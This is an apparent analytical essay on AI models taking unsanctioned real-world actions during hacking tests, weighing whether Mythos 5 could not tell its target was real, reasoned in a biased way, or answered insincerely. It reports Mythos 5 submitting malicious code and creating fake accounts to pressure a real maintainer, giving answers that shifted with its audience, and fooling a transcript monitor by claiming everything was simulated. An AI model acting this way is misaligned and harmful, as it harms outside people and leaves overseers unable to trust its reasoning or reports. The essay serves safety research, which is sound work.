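Mythos 5 rejected the idea that its target was real. Opus 4.7 accepted that its target was real but assumed it had permission, and almost never considered where that permission came from. The two models made incompatible assumptions about their surroundings, but each assumption allowed the task to continue. It would be a strange coincidence for both assumptions to have that effect if the models had merely reasoned badly, though three very different incidents are too few to prove a pattern.

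(Anthropic later found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It concerns the company less, partly because the model tried to abandon its broken task eight times and could not.)

### Outside investigations

AISI's incident took place in July 2026, during a hacking exercise in which AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. In 122 runs with several models, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), those 17 came from nine of the model's 43 runs. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

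AISI's researchers were at first unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). To find out what Mythos 5 had understood, Järviniemi and colleagues stopped the record just before the model submitted the code and edited the summary it would continue from, adding up to 16 statements or hints that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model carry on in a simulation or asked it about the maintainer.

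After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every run. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs.

This is the best evidence that Mythos 5 disregarded a conclusion it could draw. It also seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain sentence was enough to stop the upload. The position of the warning may explain the difference. Anthropic put its sentence immediately before the model's next action, while AISI put its additions in a long summary of earlier work, after which the model had up to 50 turns. The edited summary could also look contradictory, and the model remarked on this in at least one run. Asking about the harm also puts the model in a different row of its access table from the one in which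 it attacks, so its answers don't prove that the conclusion was active when it attacked.

Like Mythos 5, five other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would hurt real people. In many of their attacks, the models didn't consider real-world harm at all. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good behaviour may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions.

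They also listed 15 kinds of invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. One was that the maintainer's project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, but plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". The one-sidedness would be stronger evidence of that if they had also tested a case in which believing that a simulated person was real helped the model finish its task.

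AISI agrees with Anthropic on the diagnosis, which is some additional evidence for it because AISI did not train the model. But the two organisations shared and discussed their findings while they worked, so their conclusions are not fully independent.

The evaluation organisation METR should be able to offer a more detached view. It has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate all four of the company's incidents, with access to other transcripts and to employees. The first term was eight weeks from about September, with an option to extend, but METR had apparently published no findings about the incidents by early December. In October it published a separate piece of work, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied entirely on a report that Anthropic had written in August.

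*A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) is harsher than Anthropic's own assessment, describing "a worrying mix of flawed reasoning, harmful actions and weak safeguards". *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the company measures how often its newest model notices that it is being tested but says little about how this changes the model's behaviour, which bears on what Anthropic can learn from tests of later models.

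The same problem affects AISI's results. AISI ran 100 simulated scenarios several times each, and Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Anthropic models released later did so in 1% of runs or fewer, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement is genuine.

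### Inability, bias or insincerity

There are three main ways to explain what Mythos 5 wrote about the simulation. It may have been unable to tell that the internet was real. It may have been able to tell, but reasoned in a biased way because it wanted to finish the task. Or it may have known, or strongly suspected, that the internet was real but written something else.

Some evidence supports the inability reading. The prompt was false and the exercise was confusing. METR (2026), which had tested the model in June, saw it occasionally misread nuanced instructions and prioritise the wrong information. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model might also learn to assume that anything doubtful is simulated. But the separate instances with the same training recognised most of the evidence as real. A lack of ability also does not explain why less capable models gave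 fewer bad arguments.

Insincerity would explain the contradictory answers and another of Anthropic's results. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when it was promised that its reply was a private note the operators would not read. A model that adjusts its answers to its audience is not simply reporting what it believes. The interpretability results also suggest insincerity, but only weakly.

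The best evidence against insincerity is that the plain statement stopped the upload. Someone who thinks the model was insincere could reply that it wanted only to be able to deny knowing, which the statement made impossible. That would resemble wilful blindness, but the model doesn't clearly meet either of the Supreme Court's conditions for it. The highest probability it gave in the exchange about its target was 5%, and failing to run tests isn't the same as taking deliberate steps to avoid the truth. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning, and the model never tried to hide what it had done.

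Biased reasoning fits the results best. It explains why the model could recognise the evidence in isolation but not when recognising it would have ended the task, and why its errors favoured continuing. It also explains why hints failed where a plain statement worked, since a biased reasoner needs some ambiguity to exploit. In Anthropic's own simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, and in every one of those it said that the infrastructure, or the people and bots it dealt with, were fake. It seems to have needed the excuse. (Since these runs really were simulations, the excuse happened to be true.)

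The AISI results fit this reading least well, because Mythos 5 attacked in those runs even when it would have given the right answer about the harm if asked. A biased model may reach one conclusion when a question draws attention to the evidence and another when it is working on its task. But the right conclusion may also have had little influence on what the model did in those runs, which would be closer to plain disregard.

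On the biased reading, Mythos 5 probably did not know that its target was real when it published the package, so the knew-better argument rests on a false premise. The argument is still right that something was wrong with the model's aims, because its wish to finish the task helped determine what it believed. That wish affected the action only through the belief.

A reader of the chain of thought can easily miss a fault of this kind. One of Anthropic's monitors, an AI system that reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It classified the rest as harming nobody because the chain of thought described a simulation. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

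The repair also gives the diagnosis some support. Some of Anthropic's training exercises set the model an impossible task and reward it for accepting failure. Anthropic gave a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 a wider range of alignment exercises and scored the bias in its reasoning from 1 to 10. The copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. If Mythos 5 had only lacked the ability to recognise the real internet, practice in accepting failure should not have helped much. Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises out of the released model's training, partly because it feared that they made the model lazy, and its employees had found the version without them much more usable.
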